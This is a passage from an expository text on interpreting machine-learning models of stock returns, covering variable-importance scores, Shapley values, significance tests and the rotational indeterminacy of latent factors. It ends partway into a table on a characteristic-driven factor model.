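In a linear model such as IPCA, a reader can look up a characteristic's effect in a table. A neural network has thousands of weights that mean little individually, so researchers summarise it with variable importance, a score for how much a fitted model depends on one input. These scores are the basis for the widely repeated finding that recent price movements, liquidity and volatility matter most for forecasting stock returns. The scores separate useful inputs from noise fairly well, but they divide importance almost arbitrarily among similar characteristics.

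### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the accuracy a model loses when the researcher sets one input to zero for every stock:

VI_j = R²(all inputs) − R²(input j set to zero)

The rest of the model stays the same, without retraining. If the characteristics are ranks from −1 to 1, zero is the median, so the score measures how much worse the model fits when every company is given the median value of that characteristic.

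A second score adds up squared partial derivatives, where g is the model's output:

SSD_j = Σ(∂g(x_{i,t})/∂x_j)²

The sum of squared derivatives measures how steeply the output changes with each input, whether or not the change improves the fit. The small network in the previous section turned size and book-to-market into a loading for each of six invented companies. Alder's loading rises by 0.9 per unit of book-to-market and the other five don't change, so the squares add up to 0.81. For size, the derivative is −0.9 for Alder, zero for Elm and 0.5 for the other four, so the squares add up to 1.81. Size therefore gets 69% of the importance. Because squaring removes the sign, the measure doesn't show that a larger size lowers Alder's loading but raises four others.

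Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's performance when only the inputs in the set S are available, and let K be the number of inputs. Then input j receives

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|!·(K − |S| − 1)!/K!]·[v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j and equals the average improvement from adding input j, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs. The values for all inputs add up to the performance of the full model minus that of a model with no inputs. With 94 characteristics there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible sets, so software has to approximate the sum. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to individual forecasts.

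### The study that set the pattern

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) popularised large comparisons of forecasting methods and the importance rankings that now usually accompany them. Its 920 inputs were 94 characteristics, the product of each characteristic with each of eight economic variables such as the Treasury-bill rate, and 74 industry indicators. The table gives results for nine of the 13 methods and includes the later test on 2017–2020 from Gu's dissertation.

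| Method | R², 1987–2016 | Sharpe ratio, 1987–2016 | R², 2017–2020 | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on three characteristics | 0.16% | 0.61 | 0.20% | −0.17 |
| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.39 | 0.33% | 0.09 |
| Partial least squares | 0.27% | 0.72 | 0.26% | −0.65 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 0.88 | 0.10% | −0.44 |
| Splines without interactions | 0.19% | 0.76 | 0.31% | 0.51 |
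| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.98 | 0.25% | 0.47 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.81 | 0.21% | 0.77 |
| Network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 1.20 | 0.24% | −0.23 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.39% | 1.35 | 0.25% | 0.03 |

The first four methods are linear. The elastic net shrinks regression coefficients and drops many of them, while partial least squares and principal components regression condense the inputs into a few combinations. The spline model fits a curve to each input separately. Random forests and boosted trees combine many small decision trees, which split stocks into groups by their characteristics.

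The Sharpe ratios are for value-weighted long-short portfolios like those in the previous section. The four-layer network's portfolio earned an average of 2.3% a month before trading costs, with a monthly turnover of 127%. With equal weights, its Sharpe ratio was 2.45, but excluding the smallest companies reduced that to 1.69.

### What the models had in common

To rank the characteristics, Gu calculated the loss of R² for each one in every training sample, averaged the losses and rescaled them to add up to one. Because the scores measure how the model fits its training data, they don't separate a lasting pattern from one that the model has overfitted. The rescaling also means that the importances add up to one even for a model with almost no forecasting ability.

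The leading characteristics were broadly the same across methods. Five of the top seven were price trends: last month's return, the past year's return, the change in momentum, the industry's momentum and the stock's largest recent return. Liquidity measures, including market value, trading volume and the bid-ask spread, came next, followed by volatility and market beta. Valuation ratios and accounting measures were a weaker fourth group. The linear methods relied heavily on momentum and reversal, while trees and networks drew on a wider range of characteristics.

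The methods' results differed much more on the economic variables. The default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, received 42% of the importance in the elastic net and 0.06% in the three-layer network. Net share issuance received 1.3% and 20%, respectively. All the methods gave substantial weight to the stock market's overall book-to-market ratio, but a researcher who looked at only one method could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other variables.

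The ranking also depends on the forecast horizon. When Gu forecast annual returns, price trends became less important relative to liquidity and risk measures, and a company's industry became much more important. Monthly forecasts favour signals that change quickly, while many accounting figures change only once a year.

One of Gu's checks on the ranking compared importances based on squared derivatives with those based on R². The two measures had a correlation of at least 84% within each network. Both are computed from the same fitted model, so their agreement can't show that the model is right.

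A second check added five placebo characteristics, simulated to be as persistent as real ones but unrelated to future returns. They ranked among the least important inputs, alongside indicators for "sin" stocks and for companies starting or stopping dividends. This is good evidence that the score doesn't assign high importance to pure noise. The test was easy, however, because the placebos didn't resemble any useful characteristic.

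Gu's simulations included a harder case, in which three inputs determined expected returns, three others were closely related to them but redundant, and the remaining 194 were noise. In the three-layer network, the three real inputs together received 78% of the importance, the three redundant ones together received 11%, and the average noise input received 0.06%. Most of the importance therefore went to the right inputs, but the average redundant input still received about 60 times as much as the average noise input. Gu concludes that highly correlated inputs are difficult to distinguish, and that the best forecasting model often differs from the true one.

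### Plots of effects and interactions

Gu plotted forecasts against one characteristic, holding the others at their medians, to find the direction of its effect. In the three-layer network, moving a company from the median size to the 20th percentile raised its expected return by about 2.4% a year. Moving its volatility from the median to the 80th percentile lowered its expected return by about 3%. The penalised linear model's forecasts barely changed with either characteristic. Accruals, a well-known accounting predictor, had almost no effect on the forecasts of any method plotted.

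Other plots varied two characteristics at once. Reversal, the tendency of one month's winners to do badly the next, was strongest among small companies, where the relationship between the two months' returns was close to a straight line. Among large companies, it appeared mainly after a positive return. Momentum and the tendency of volatile stocks to earn low returns were both strongest among large companies. Among small companies, the relationship between volatility and returns was hump-shaped.

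Some effects varied with the state of the market. The size effect was larger when the market was cheap relative to book value and companies were issuing few shares. The tendency of volatile stocks to earn low returns was stronger when valuations and share issuance were high.

These plots are the most interpretable output of the study, and Gu uses them to argue that "black box" is partly a misnomer. But the study plots only four of the 4,371 possible pairs of its 94 characteristics, plus four combinations of characteristics with economic variables. Holding everything else at the median can also describe companies that hardly exist. A company with a tiny market value but median dollar trading volume would be very unusual, so the network is largely extrapolating there.

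### The autoencoder's ranking

A return forecast combines factor loadings with alpha, so the ranking above can't show which of the two a characteristic contributes to. The conditional autoencoder has no alpha, and Gu scored its inputs by how much total R² fell when each was removed.

The same three groups of characteristics ranked highest. In the nonlinear autoencoder with two hidden layers, the leading characteristics were market value, last month's return, two volatility measures, six-month momentum and market beta. The top 20 characteristics accounted for about 90% of the importance in the nonlinear versions and about 80% in the linear one. Gu also scored the loading and factor networks separately, by setting a characteristic to zero in one and leaving it unchanged in the other, and the rankings were similar.

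Gu regards the consistency across two different objectives as a sign of robustness. It suggests that the characteristics that forecast returns also help explain which stocks move together. But part of the agreement may arise because both models minimise squared errors with every stock weighted equally. Small, volatile stocks have the largest squared returns, so inputs that identify them can reduce the error more in either model.

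Book-to-market ranked only 20th in importance in the nonlinear autoencoders. In the forecasting study, it ranked 34th when Gu added up each characteristic's ranks across methods, but sales-to-price ranked ninth and earnings-to-price 17th. These two ratios also compare a company's price with its fundamentals, so book-to-market's low rank doesn't mean that the models made no use of value.

### Two characteristics that resemble each other

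Suppose two characteristics x1 and x2, such as two valuation ratios, each have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.9. One model forecasts a stock's return next month, in percent, as 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Another forecasts it as 1.0·x1.

The variance of the first forecast is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.95. Its covariance with the second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, which is also 0.95. The correlation between the two forecasts is 0.95/√0.95, or about 0.97, so an investor using either one would buy and sell almost the same stocks.

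To calculate the importances, suppose that the first model gives the true expected returns and that the average squared monthly return is 100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10%. The first model then has an R² of 0.95% and the second 0.90%. The table reports derivatives as averages of their squares and all other entries in percentage points of R².

| Score | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2: x1 | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2: x2 | 1.0·x1: x1 | 1.0·x1: x2 |
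|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared derivative | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Loss of R² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shapley, missing input set to zero | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shapley, missing input estimated from the other | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Most of the scores split importance equally in the first model and give it all to x1 in the second. These scores describe each formula correctly, but the second model's scores don't show that x2 is unrelated to expected returns. A slightly different sample or random starting point could determine which of the two models training produces.

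The last row uses a version of Shapley values that fills in a missing input with its best estimate given the others. This makes the two models look alike but gives half the credit in the second model to a characteristic that the formula doesn't contain. That may suit a researcher who wants to know which characteristics carry information about returns. It would mislead a bank's validator who needs to know what the model will do if the data feed for x2 fails.

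Measured importance changes again if the researcher retrains the model after removing a characteristic. Without x1, the first model's forecast becomes 0.95·x2 and R² falls only from 0.95% to 0.90%. Removing x2 instead lowers R² by the same amount. By this measure neither characteristic matters much, although removing both would leave the model with no forecasting ability.

### Grouping characteristics into themes

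The usual remedy is to score groups of similar characteristics, such as all the valuation ratios. Setting x1 and x2 to zero together lowers R² by 0.95 points in the first model and 0.90 in the second, so the group has nearly the same importance in both, regardless of how each model divides its weight within the group.

This works only if the researcher sets every characteristic in the group to zero at once. Adding up the separate losses instead gives 0.50 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which brings back the original problem. The groups in Gu's study are looser because he scored characteristics one at a time and then described the leading ones by theme.

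Assigning characteristics to themes also requires judgment. Gu, Kelly and Xiu count market value as a liquidity measure, while Fama and French built a separate size factor from it. Gu, Kelly and Xiu also place a stock's largest recent return among the price trends, but it could equally be grouped with volatility, because volatile stocks are more likely to have had a very large return. Moving either characteristic would change the total importance of the themes involved. Larger themes also tend to score higher because they have more members, which matters when a data set contains a dozen versions of momentum and one of accruals.

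### Testing whether an input matters at all

An importance score has no natural threshold. Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2023), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, developed a significance test that plays the role of the t-test in an ordinary regression. If f is the true function linking inputs to expected returns, the null hypothesis for input j is

E[(∂f/∂x_j)²] = 0

Under this hypothesis, changing the input never changes the expected return. The test statistic is the average squared derivative of the fitted network, multiplied by a scaling factor. Even a useless input will have a positive average, because a fitted network is never perfectly flat. The test therefore needs to establish how large the statistic could be by chance, which it does by simulation:

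1. Generate 100 networks with random weights.
2. Measure how their outputs vary together across the data, and draw a set of random numbers, one per network, with the same pattern of covariances.
3. Choose the network with the highest number and calculate its average squared derivative for input j.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the real statistic.

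In trials on artificial data, three of the 100 or 200 inputs affected expected returns. With the basic settings and a 1% threshold, the test detected each one in 59% to 75% of the samples. Three other inputs had no effect of their own but were correlated with the real ones. The test wrongly flagged each of these in 5% to 12% of the samples, compared with about 1% for a test with the correct error rate. Fallahgoul and colleagues call the false-positive rate low, which is fair for unrelated noise but not for correlated inputs.

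They then applied the test to US stocks from 1967 to 2019, with 78 characteristics and eight economic variables. They required complete records, which cut the sample from 26,300 stocks to 4,826. The five characteristics with the largest test statistics were last month's return, the volatility of share turnover, share turnover itself, dollar trading volume and the change in six-month momentum. This list is close to Gu's. None of the economic variables was significant at the 1% level.

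In the paper's published p-values, no characteristic is significant at the 1% level in all five of the networks tested, although the paper concludes that a limited number are. Last month's return comes closest. It is significant at that level in four networks and has a p-value of 0.024 in the fifth, which makes it the only characteristic significant at the 5% level in all five.

The p-values are best treated as rough. The theory assumes independent observations, whereas stocks in the same month tend to rise and fall together. It also doesn't determine a constant in the scaling factor, and Fallahgoul and colleagues used a different factor for each network, ranging from 106 to 206. The choice of factor affects which inputs cross a significance threshold, but not their ranking within a network. Most of the p-values are close to 0.09, so a modest change in the factor could move dozens of characteristics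 across the 10% threshold.

### Does nonlinearity drive the networks' gains?

Gu attributes the networks' advantage to interactions between characteristics, based mainly on a comparison of methods. The spline model allows curved effects but no interactions, and its R² of 0.19% was below that of the best linear methods. Trees and networks, which allow both, reached 0.33% to 0.40%.

The inference is reasonable, but the differences are statistically weaker than the ranking suggests. In the study's own tests of forecast accuracy, the three-layer network's advantage had a test statistic of 1.39 over partial least squares and 1.20 over principal components regression, both well below the conventional threshold of 1.96. In 2017–2020 the elastic net and the spline model forecast better than any network, though four years is too short a period to establish which models are better.

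Esakia and Goltz (2025) designed a more direct test, which Rubesam describes in a commentary with the same title as their paper, *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* They compared ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, with a three-layer network. They gave each model either a few well-known characteristics, such as size and momentum, or all 94. This design separates the benefit of a more flexible model from that of more information.

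They also varied how realistic the trading was. The standard setting kept the smallest companies in the sample, ignored trading costs, and gave the models the benefit of hindsight by letting them use characteristics before researchers had discovered them. The realistic setting removed the smallest companies, subtracted trading costs, and added each characteristic only once it was publicly known.

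Rubesam reports that the network with the full set of characteristics earned 3.63% a month in the standard setting and 0.79% in the realistic one. With only the well-known characteristics, switching from the linear model to the network raised the realistic return from −0.07% to 0.14%, but the difference was not significant. With the full set, the gain from the network was significant only at the 10% level. Moving from the linear model with the well-known characteristics to the network with the full set added 0.86 percentage points, which was significant at the 1% level. Using the network instead of the linear model mattered even less when the strategies could not sell short.

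On these figures, giving the network the wider set of characteristics added 0.65 points a month, about three times the 0.21 points added by switching to a network while keeping the narrow set. The nonlinear models still produced more accurate forecasts. One possible explanation is that some of the nonlinear patterns, such as the strong reversal among small companies in Gu's plots, are in stocks that are expensive to trade. Ruglioni and Filipovic likewise found a clearer gain from nonlinear loadings in the ranking of stocks than in the Sharpe ratio.

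### From important to meaningful

An importance score passes the naming test from the first section, but it doesn't show the direction of the effect, which an economic explanation needs at a minimum. "Price trends", the leading theme in these rankings, combines effects with opposite signs. Stocks with high returns over the past year tend to have high returns afterward, while stocks with a high return last month tend to have low ones. A theory of why investors underreact to news would fit the first pattern but not the second.

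Partial derivatives keep the sign if the researcher doesn't square them. Kapetanios and Kempf (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling for Asset Pricing*, used this to generalise a standard regression method that Fama and James MacBeth introduced in 1973. In its original form, the method first estimates each stock's factor loadings from its past returns. It then regresses all the stocks' returns on those loadings, separately for each month. The coefficients are that month's estimated prices of risk, and their average over time estimates the risk premium. A common shortcut treats characteristics as if they were loadings and skips the first step:

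r_{i,t+1} = Σ_k λ_{k,t}·c_{k,i,t} + ε_{i,t+1}

Here c_{k,i,t} is characteristic k of stock i, and λ_{k,t} is its price in month t. In this linear formula, λ is also the derivative of the expected return with respect to the characteristic. Kapetanios and Kempf replace the formula with a network g_t and, in the simplest version, average its derivatives over the month's N stocks:

λ_{k,t} = (1/N)·Σ_i ∂g_t(c_{i,t})/∂c_{k,i,t}

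If the network is linear, the derivatives are the ordinary coefficients. If it isn't, each stock has its own derivative, so a researcher can compare a characteristic's effect across industries or company sizes without refitting the model. Averaging the derivatives can hide opposing effects. In the six-company example, the average derivative for size is +0.18, but Alder's is −0.9.

They also added a penalty on the derivatives to the training objective, which pushes the slopes for unhelpful characteristics towards zero. On US stocks from 1980 to 2020, with 103 characteristics, the penalty raised the average R² across stocks from 0.92% to 16.12%. With a preselected set of 49 characteristics it made little difference, and an ordinary penalty on the network's weights did slightly better. The penalty therefore seems most useful for discarding redundant inputs. The slopes also changed over time.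 The estimated premium on return on assets jumped during the financial crisis and then levelled off, which a single importance score for the whole period would not show.

Kapetanios and Kempf call these slopes prices of risk, but this assumes that a characteristic is a risk exposure. The slope would be the same if investors had mispriced the stocks. Suppose a stock falls sharply one month and recovers the next. Traders who bought during the fall may have earned a fair reward for taking on shares that others urgently wanted to sell, or the sellers may have overreacted to bad news. In either case, last month's return would have the same importance and negative slope. Gu acknowledges this limit for return forecasts: "The measurements do not tell us about economic mechanisms or equilibria."

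Momentum can rank high in importance even when the known momentum factor doesn't explain a model's profits. Price trends led the rankings, but the five Fama–French factors and momentum together explained only about 20% of the variation in the four-layer network's portfolio returns and left an alpha of 1.76% a month. The network evidently used past returns in ways that a simple portfolio of winners minus losers doesn't capture.

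The autoencoder's ranking comes closest to separating exposure from mispricing, because a characteristic can raise total R² in that model only by helping to explain how stocks move with the factors. But the ranking is not evidence that investors receive a premium for the exposure. Differences in average returns account for a tiny part of monthly variation in returns, so a characteristic could rank first by this measure and have no relation to expected returns.

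## Can latent factors be given economic names?

A variable-importance score describes a model as a whole. To name one of the model's factors, a researcher must first identify that factor's return series. Stock returns alone determine latent factors only up to an invertible linear transformation, because replacing the factors with linear combinations of them and adjusting the loadings to match can give exactly the same fitted returns.

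### Two sets of factors with the same fit

Suppose a stock has loadings of 1.0 and 0.5 on two latent factors, which return 2% and 1% this month. Its fitted return is 1.0 × 2% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%. Now replace the factors with their sum, which returns 3%, and their difference, which returns 1%. With loadings of 0.75 and 0.25, the fitted return is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 1%, which is 2.5% again.

The same replacement works for every stock in every month. If the old loadings are β₁ and β₂, the new ones are (β₁ + β₂)/2 and (β₁ − β₂)/2. More generally, for any invertible matrix A,

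β·f = (β·A⁻¹)·(A·f)

Econometricians call this rotational indeterminacy, although A can stretch the factors as well as rotate them. Both pairs give the same total R², predictive R², alphas and highest Sharpe ratio attainable from the factors, so none of these measures can distinguish the pairs.

The properties of individual factors do change. Suppose the original pair is a value factor and a size factor, uncorrelated and equally volatile. Their sum has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them, and their difference has a correlation of 0.71 with value and −0.71 with size. A researcher whose software happened to produce the sum and the difference would find two blends of value and size, but neither factor on its own.

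Two researchers using the same model could even report different numbers of factors that earn a premium. One could report value and size, which both earn premiums. The other could replace them with two mixtures, where two parts value plus one part size earns 1.0% a month and one part value minus two parts size earns nothing. The mixtures are uncorrelated and fit returns as well as the original factors.

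Hand-built factors can be mixed in the same way without affecting how well they price stocks. HML, the standard value factor, differs from other such mixtures because Fama and French chose to sort stocks on book-to-market before they looked at the fit.

### Conditions that fix the factors

Statisticians remove the freedom by convention. With K factors, the matrix A has K² free numbers, so determining them takes K² conditions. Principal components analysis requires the factors to be uncorrelated with a variance of one, which gives K(K + 1)/2 conditions. It also requires the columns of the loading table to be at right angles, which gives the other K(K − 1)/2. For five factors, that is 15 + 10 = 25 conditions. Only the order and signs of the factors are still undetermined, and the usual order is from strongest to weakest.

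Gersing (2024), in *Actually, There is No Rotational Indeterminacy in the Approximate Factor Model*, proved that under these conditions the estimated principal components converge to fixed limits, apart from their signs, as the numbers of stocks and months grow. This was in doubt because adding a stock to the data changes every component, so the estimates might have had no fixed limit. In the limit, the first component is the strongest common direction in returns, the second is the strongest direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

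The proof assumes that no two factors are equally strong. When two are close to equal, a small change in the sample can change both into different mixtures of the two. The "strongest direction" is also defined statistically, so it may not correspond to anything an economist would recognise.

Economic names probably won't fit latent factors exactly. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* (2023) quotes the economists Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng as saying that "any labeling of the factors is imperfect". They pointed out that principal components are uncorrelated by construction, whereas economic concepts such as output and unemployment are correlated. Stock factors have the same problem. Value companies tend to invest little, so the value and investment factors overlap, and no set of uncorrelated components can contain both.

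### Rotation in a neural network

Factors can still be mixed without changing the fit when a network replaces the linear formula. In the conditional autoencoder, which computes loadings from characteristics and factors from portfolio returns, the last step on each side is linear. Multiplying the last layer of the loading network by a matrix and the factor weights by the matching inverse gives different factors and the same fit. The penalty on large weights favours some mixtures only because their weights are smaller. DeLise, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, describe how even an autoencoder with no hidden activation matches principal components only in the space they span together. Its individual factors can therefore differ from the individual components.

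An ordinary autoencoder with a multilayer encoder and decoder leaves its latent factors even less uniquely determined, because a flexible decoder can undo nonlinear transformations of the factors as well as linear ones.

Ma (2021), in *Conditional Latent Factor Models Via Econometrics-Based Neural Networks*, pointed out that without further conditions, a conditional autoencoder's factors are not comparable across samples. "Factor 1" from one training run may be a mixture of factors 2 and 4 from another. Ma computes each month's factors by regressing returns on the loadings, and then imposes three conditions:

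- Across stocks and months, the loadings on different factors are uncorrelated and have the same average size.
- The factors are uncorrelated, with the largest first.
- Each factor has a positive average return, which fixes its sign.

The conditions have little downside because a researcher can impose them after training. Ma applied them to nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1974 to 2016, with 94 characteristics. The first factor accounted for over 80% of the variation in the factors, and the first two together for over 95%.

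To name the latent factors, Ma set one characteristic at a time to zero and measured how much less the loadings varied. Market beta and share turnover mattered most for the first factor, and volatility and momentum for the second, so Ma called them "Market+Turnover" and "Volatility+Momentum". These names are hard to use in a theory and leave out a lot. A linear regression on the characteristics explained only 45% of the variation in the first loading, even though 79 of the 94 characteristics had significant coefficients.

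### Matching factors to characteristics

*Inferential Theory for Pricing Errors with Latent Factors and Firm Characteristics* (2025) uses observable company fundamentals to give factors economic meaning. The simplest way to link latent factors to these fundamentals after training is to correlate each factor, or its weights, with a list of candidates.

*Is attention truly all we need?* (2025) uses this method on a network that compresses 182 known factors into 128 learned ones. The paper correlates each of the 20 most important learned factors with the original 182. The sum of an original factor's correlations measures its overall presence in the model, and its largest correlation measures its link to a single learned factor.

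If a learned factor were unrelated to 182 independent candidates, its strongest correlation with any of them over 120 months would still typically be a little over 0.25, which is large enough to look meaningful. Real candidates also overlap, so several names may fit a factor about equally well. The sum is no more reliable, because it depends on how the network happened to mix its factors.

Another approach is to reduce the number of weights in each factor before interpreting it. *Interpretable Sparse Proximate Factors for Large Dimensions* (2018) approximates each latent factor using only a few of its largest components, and reports that finding a meaningful rotation is usually easier afterwards. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity* offers some support for this, showing that zeros in the true loadings can survive the rotation that principal components impose. Factors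 with fewer weights are easier to name, but the name describes the approximation rather than the original factor.

### Regressing latent factors on known ones

Regressing a latent factor on several hand-built factors tests several possible names at once and shows how much of the latent factor's variation they leave unexplained. In *Machine Learning and Factor-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Conlon, Cotter and Kynigakis (2021) used data from 1960 to 2019. Each month, they extracted five latent factors from the previous 20 years of returns on the 100 largest US stocks, then regressed each latent factor on the five Fama–French factors. Their autoencoder was a standard one that did not use company characteristics.

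The table gives the average R² over 438 of these 20-year windows. The last column gives the range that must contain the average of the five R² values.

| Method | Best-explained factors | Other factors | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 34–36% (first and third) | 8–15% | 18–23% |
| Sparse principal components | 33% (first), 27% (third) | 14–22% | 20–25% |
| Partial least squares | Almost 50% (first) | 13–23% | 20–28% |
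| Autoencoder | None stands out | 18–25% | 18–25% |

The principal components could be partly matched to known factors. The market factor mattered most for the first component, value for the third, profitability for the fourth and investment for the fifth, while no factor stood out for the second. The autoencoder's factors had no strong link to any single known factor, and Conlon and colleagues concluded that the Fama–French factors could not adequately explain them.

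On average, however, the Fama–French factors explained about as much of the autoencoder's factors as of the principal components (last column). The explained variation was spread evenly across the autoencoder's factors, as it would be if they were arbitrary mixtures without a fixed order. Mixing uncorrelated factors into other uncorrelated factors changes the individual R² values but not their average. In the earlier example, a regression on value alone explains 100% of the value factor and none of the size factor, but 50% of their sum and 50% of their difference. The argument is only approximate here, because an autoencoder's factors can be correlated with each other. But a low R² for each factor is weak evidence that the network found something new.

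The signs show the same problem. The t-statistics of the third principal component on value ranged from −11 to 11 across windows. A factor can't switch from strongly pro-value to strongly anti-value as the window moves, so the software probably assigned the sign separately in each window. Averaging the coefficients across windows would have cancelled positive values against negative ones and hidden a strong link to value.

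The low R² for the first component, which is close to the market in most studies, probably arises instead because Conlon and colleagues replaced each month's returns with ranks across stocks before extracting the factors. Ranking removes most of the movement that all stocks share.

Using other known factors did not help much. The q-factor model with expected growth explained 14% to 21% of each autoencoder factor. Among 110 candidate long-short portfolios, those built from accounting characteristics were the most influential group for every method. However, the study added up importance within each group, which favours groups with more portfolios.

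The unnamed factors were still useful. Portfolios built to minimize risk using covariances from autoencoders or sparse principal components had an annual standard deviation of returns up to three percentage points lower than an equally weighted portfolio of all the stocks.

### Matching factors to the economy

Linking a factor to macroeconomic series would be more informative than linking it to a sorted portfolio, because it could show that the factor follows the state of the economy. Conlon and colleagues found that interest rates and exchange rates were most closely related to the first principal component and to the autoencoder factors. For the autoencoder factors, labour-market, money and credit series came next. However, some series will always rank first in a large collection, so the ranking alone does not show that a factor follows the economy.

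Macroeconomists face the same difficulty when summarising the economy with a few latent factors. *A Regularized Factor-augmented Vector Autoregressive Model* (2019) regresses each latent factor on the observed series and looks for groups with a high R². Only five of the eight factors chosen by a standard criterion had such a group. A version that shrinks small loadings to zero produced five clearer factors, corresponding to the labour market, prices, industrial production, the stock market and credit spreads. An alternative is to choose a "naming variable" for each factor in advance, but the paper calls that choice rather arbitrary and finds that it greatly affects the results.

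In *基于自编码机器学习的金融大数据资产定价研究*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues related the returns of an autoencoder-based portfolio of Chinese stocks to economic conditions from 2007 to 2018. The portfolio's monthly return, adjusted for the Fama–French factors, was 1.72 percentage points higher after months when gross domestic product was above its median, and 2.12 points lower after months when market volatility was above its median. It was also 1.29 points lower when tax revenue was high, although that estimate was only marginally significant. Tax revenue usually rises with output, yet the two had opposite associations with returns, so no single economic name obviously fits the portfolio.

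### Comparing whole sets of factors

Canonical correlation avoids the rotation problem by comparing two sets of factors as wholes. It finds the mixture of the first set and the mixture of the second that are most correlated with each other. It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as factors in the smaller set. Comparing value and size with their sum and difference gives two canonical correlations of exactly one, although no single factor in one set has a correlation above 0.71 with a factor in the other.

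The number of factors that two sets share is the number of canonical correlations between them that equal one. *Three Common Factors* (2025) extends a test that counts these correlations to models whose loadings change over time. A researcher could use such a test to check whether two training runs, or an autoencoder and a linear model, found the same factors.

Ma compared six latent factors with 13 financial indicators, including the market's dividend yield, Treasury-bill rates and the default spread. The indicators tracked the first two factors well in normal times but much less well during financial crises. This counts against the view that the factors measure the state of the economy, because investors should care most about the economy during crises. Some of the correlation in normal times may also be due to chance, since the method searches over every mixture of the 13 indicators.

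A high canonical correlation shows that two sets overlap without naming any factor in either. But a researcher can turn the question round and start from a variable that already has a name. The method in Giglio and Xiu (2017), in *Inference on Risk Premia in the Presence of Omitted Factors*, estimates the risk premium of an observable factor in three steps:

1. Extract latent factors from the returns of many assets.
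2. Estimate each latent factor's premium.
3. Regress the observable factor on the latent ones, multiply each coefficient by the corresponding premium, and add up the results.

The estimated premium does not depend on the rotation. In the earlier example, the sum earns 0.6% a month and the difference 0.2%. Value is half the sum plus half the difference, so its premium is 0.5 × 0.6% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.4%, the same as before. The method also works when the researcher has measured the named variable with error or left out other factors. It gives an economic name to one combination of the latent factors but not to the individual factors, which is about as much as the data can support.

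### What should count as a factor?

*A Protocol for Factor Identification* (Pukthuanthong, Roll and Subrahmanyam, 2017) proposes rules for deciding whether a named candidate is a genuine risk factor. The candidate must be related to the way returns move together, investors must earn a premium for exposure to it, and its Sharpe ratio must not be so high that the premium is implausible as compensation for risk.

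The first rule reflects how much stocks move together. From 2001 to 2010, the S&P 500 had an annual volatility of 16.3%, while the average company in it had a volatility of 36.1%. If 500 such companies had moved independently, an equally weighted portfolio of them would have had a volatility below 2%.

Candidate factors can fail in different ways. A diversifiable factor moves some stocks together but earns no premium. A characteristic may predict returns without any link to co-movement, which Pukthuanthong and colleagues consider the most interesting case for investors because it offers a possible profit without the risk. A market factor, a profitability factor and portfolios that track macroeconomic variables passed their tests. Many characteristic-based factors failed, although several of the underlying characteristics earned premia. The journal version, *A Protocol for Factor Identification*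 (2019), reports the same conclusions.

Latent factors extracted from returns pass the first rule almost automatically, because they are extracted to explain co-movement. Pukthuanthong and colleagues warn that the extraction yields only mixtures of the true factors, that the factors may change over time, and that it also picks up diversifiable factors, such as an industry.

### Eleven factors from company fundamentals

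*The Fundamental Structure of Risk* (Alexandre Alouadi and Charles-Albert Lehalle, July 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to show that a neural network's factors have economic identities. Its Characteristic-Driven Dynamic Factor Model (CD-DFM) predicts how stocks will move together rather than which will earn higher returns.

The data cover 239 S&P 500 companies that were in the sample on every trading day from 2011 to 2024. The 22 characteristics include size, book-to-market, leverage, return on equity, the volume and tone of news, and the company's sector and stock exchange. Ten more give the shares of revenue linked to particular regions and commodities. Alouadi and Lehalle left out momentum, volatility and everything else calculated from past returns. Most inputs change quarterly or less often.

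The model works in five steps:

1. A network converts each stock's characteristics into 64 numbers, which give its position on a kind of map.
2. A formula converts the position into memberships in 11 groups. They are positive and add up to one.
3. The first factor is the average return of all the stocks. Each of the other ten buys stocks with an above-average membership in one group and sells short those with a below-average one.
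4. A separate formula converts each stock's position into its loadings on the 11 factors, which can be negative.
5. The model combines the loadings with the factors' recent behaviour to predict the covariance of returns over the next 252 trading days.

In symbols, the weights of factor k and the predicted covariance matrix are

w_k = (z_k − z̄_k)/Σ|z_k − z̄_k| and Σ̂ = γ·β·Σ_f·β′ + Ψ

Here z_k lists the stocks' memberships in group k and z̄_k is their average. Σ_f is the covariance of the factors over the past year, Ψ holds each stock's own residual variance, and γ is a learned scale. Training puts 70% of the weight on a loss that is high when the predicted covariance makes the next year's returns look improbable:

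log det Σ̂ + average of r′·Σ̂⁻¹·r

The other 30% goes to the ordinary error in reconstructing returns. A rule sets the number of factors by counting the common directions in the training returns that are too strong to be noise.

Memberships must be positive and sum to one, so the network can't mix its factors as freely as an autoencoder can. This reduces the rotation problem but doesn't eliminate it, and the numbering of the ten groups is still arbitrary.

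Alouadi and Lehalle name each factor after its "home" sector, the one whose companies have the highest average membership. The concentration columns show the average for companies in that sector divided by the average for all others, first for memberships and then for absolute loadings. The R² figures are for each factor on its own.

| Factor | Home sector | Membership concentration | Loading concentration | R² | Most correlated characteristics |
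|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whole market | – | 1.00 | 36.4% | – |
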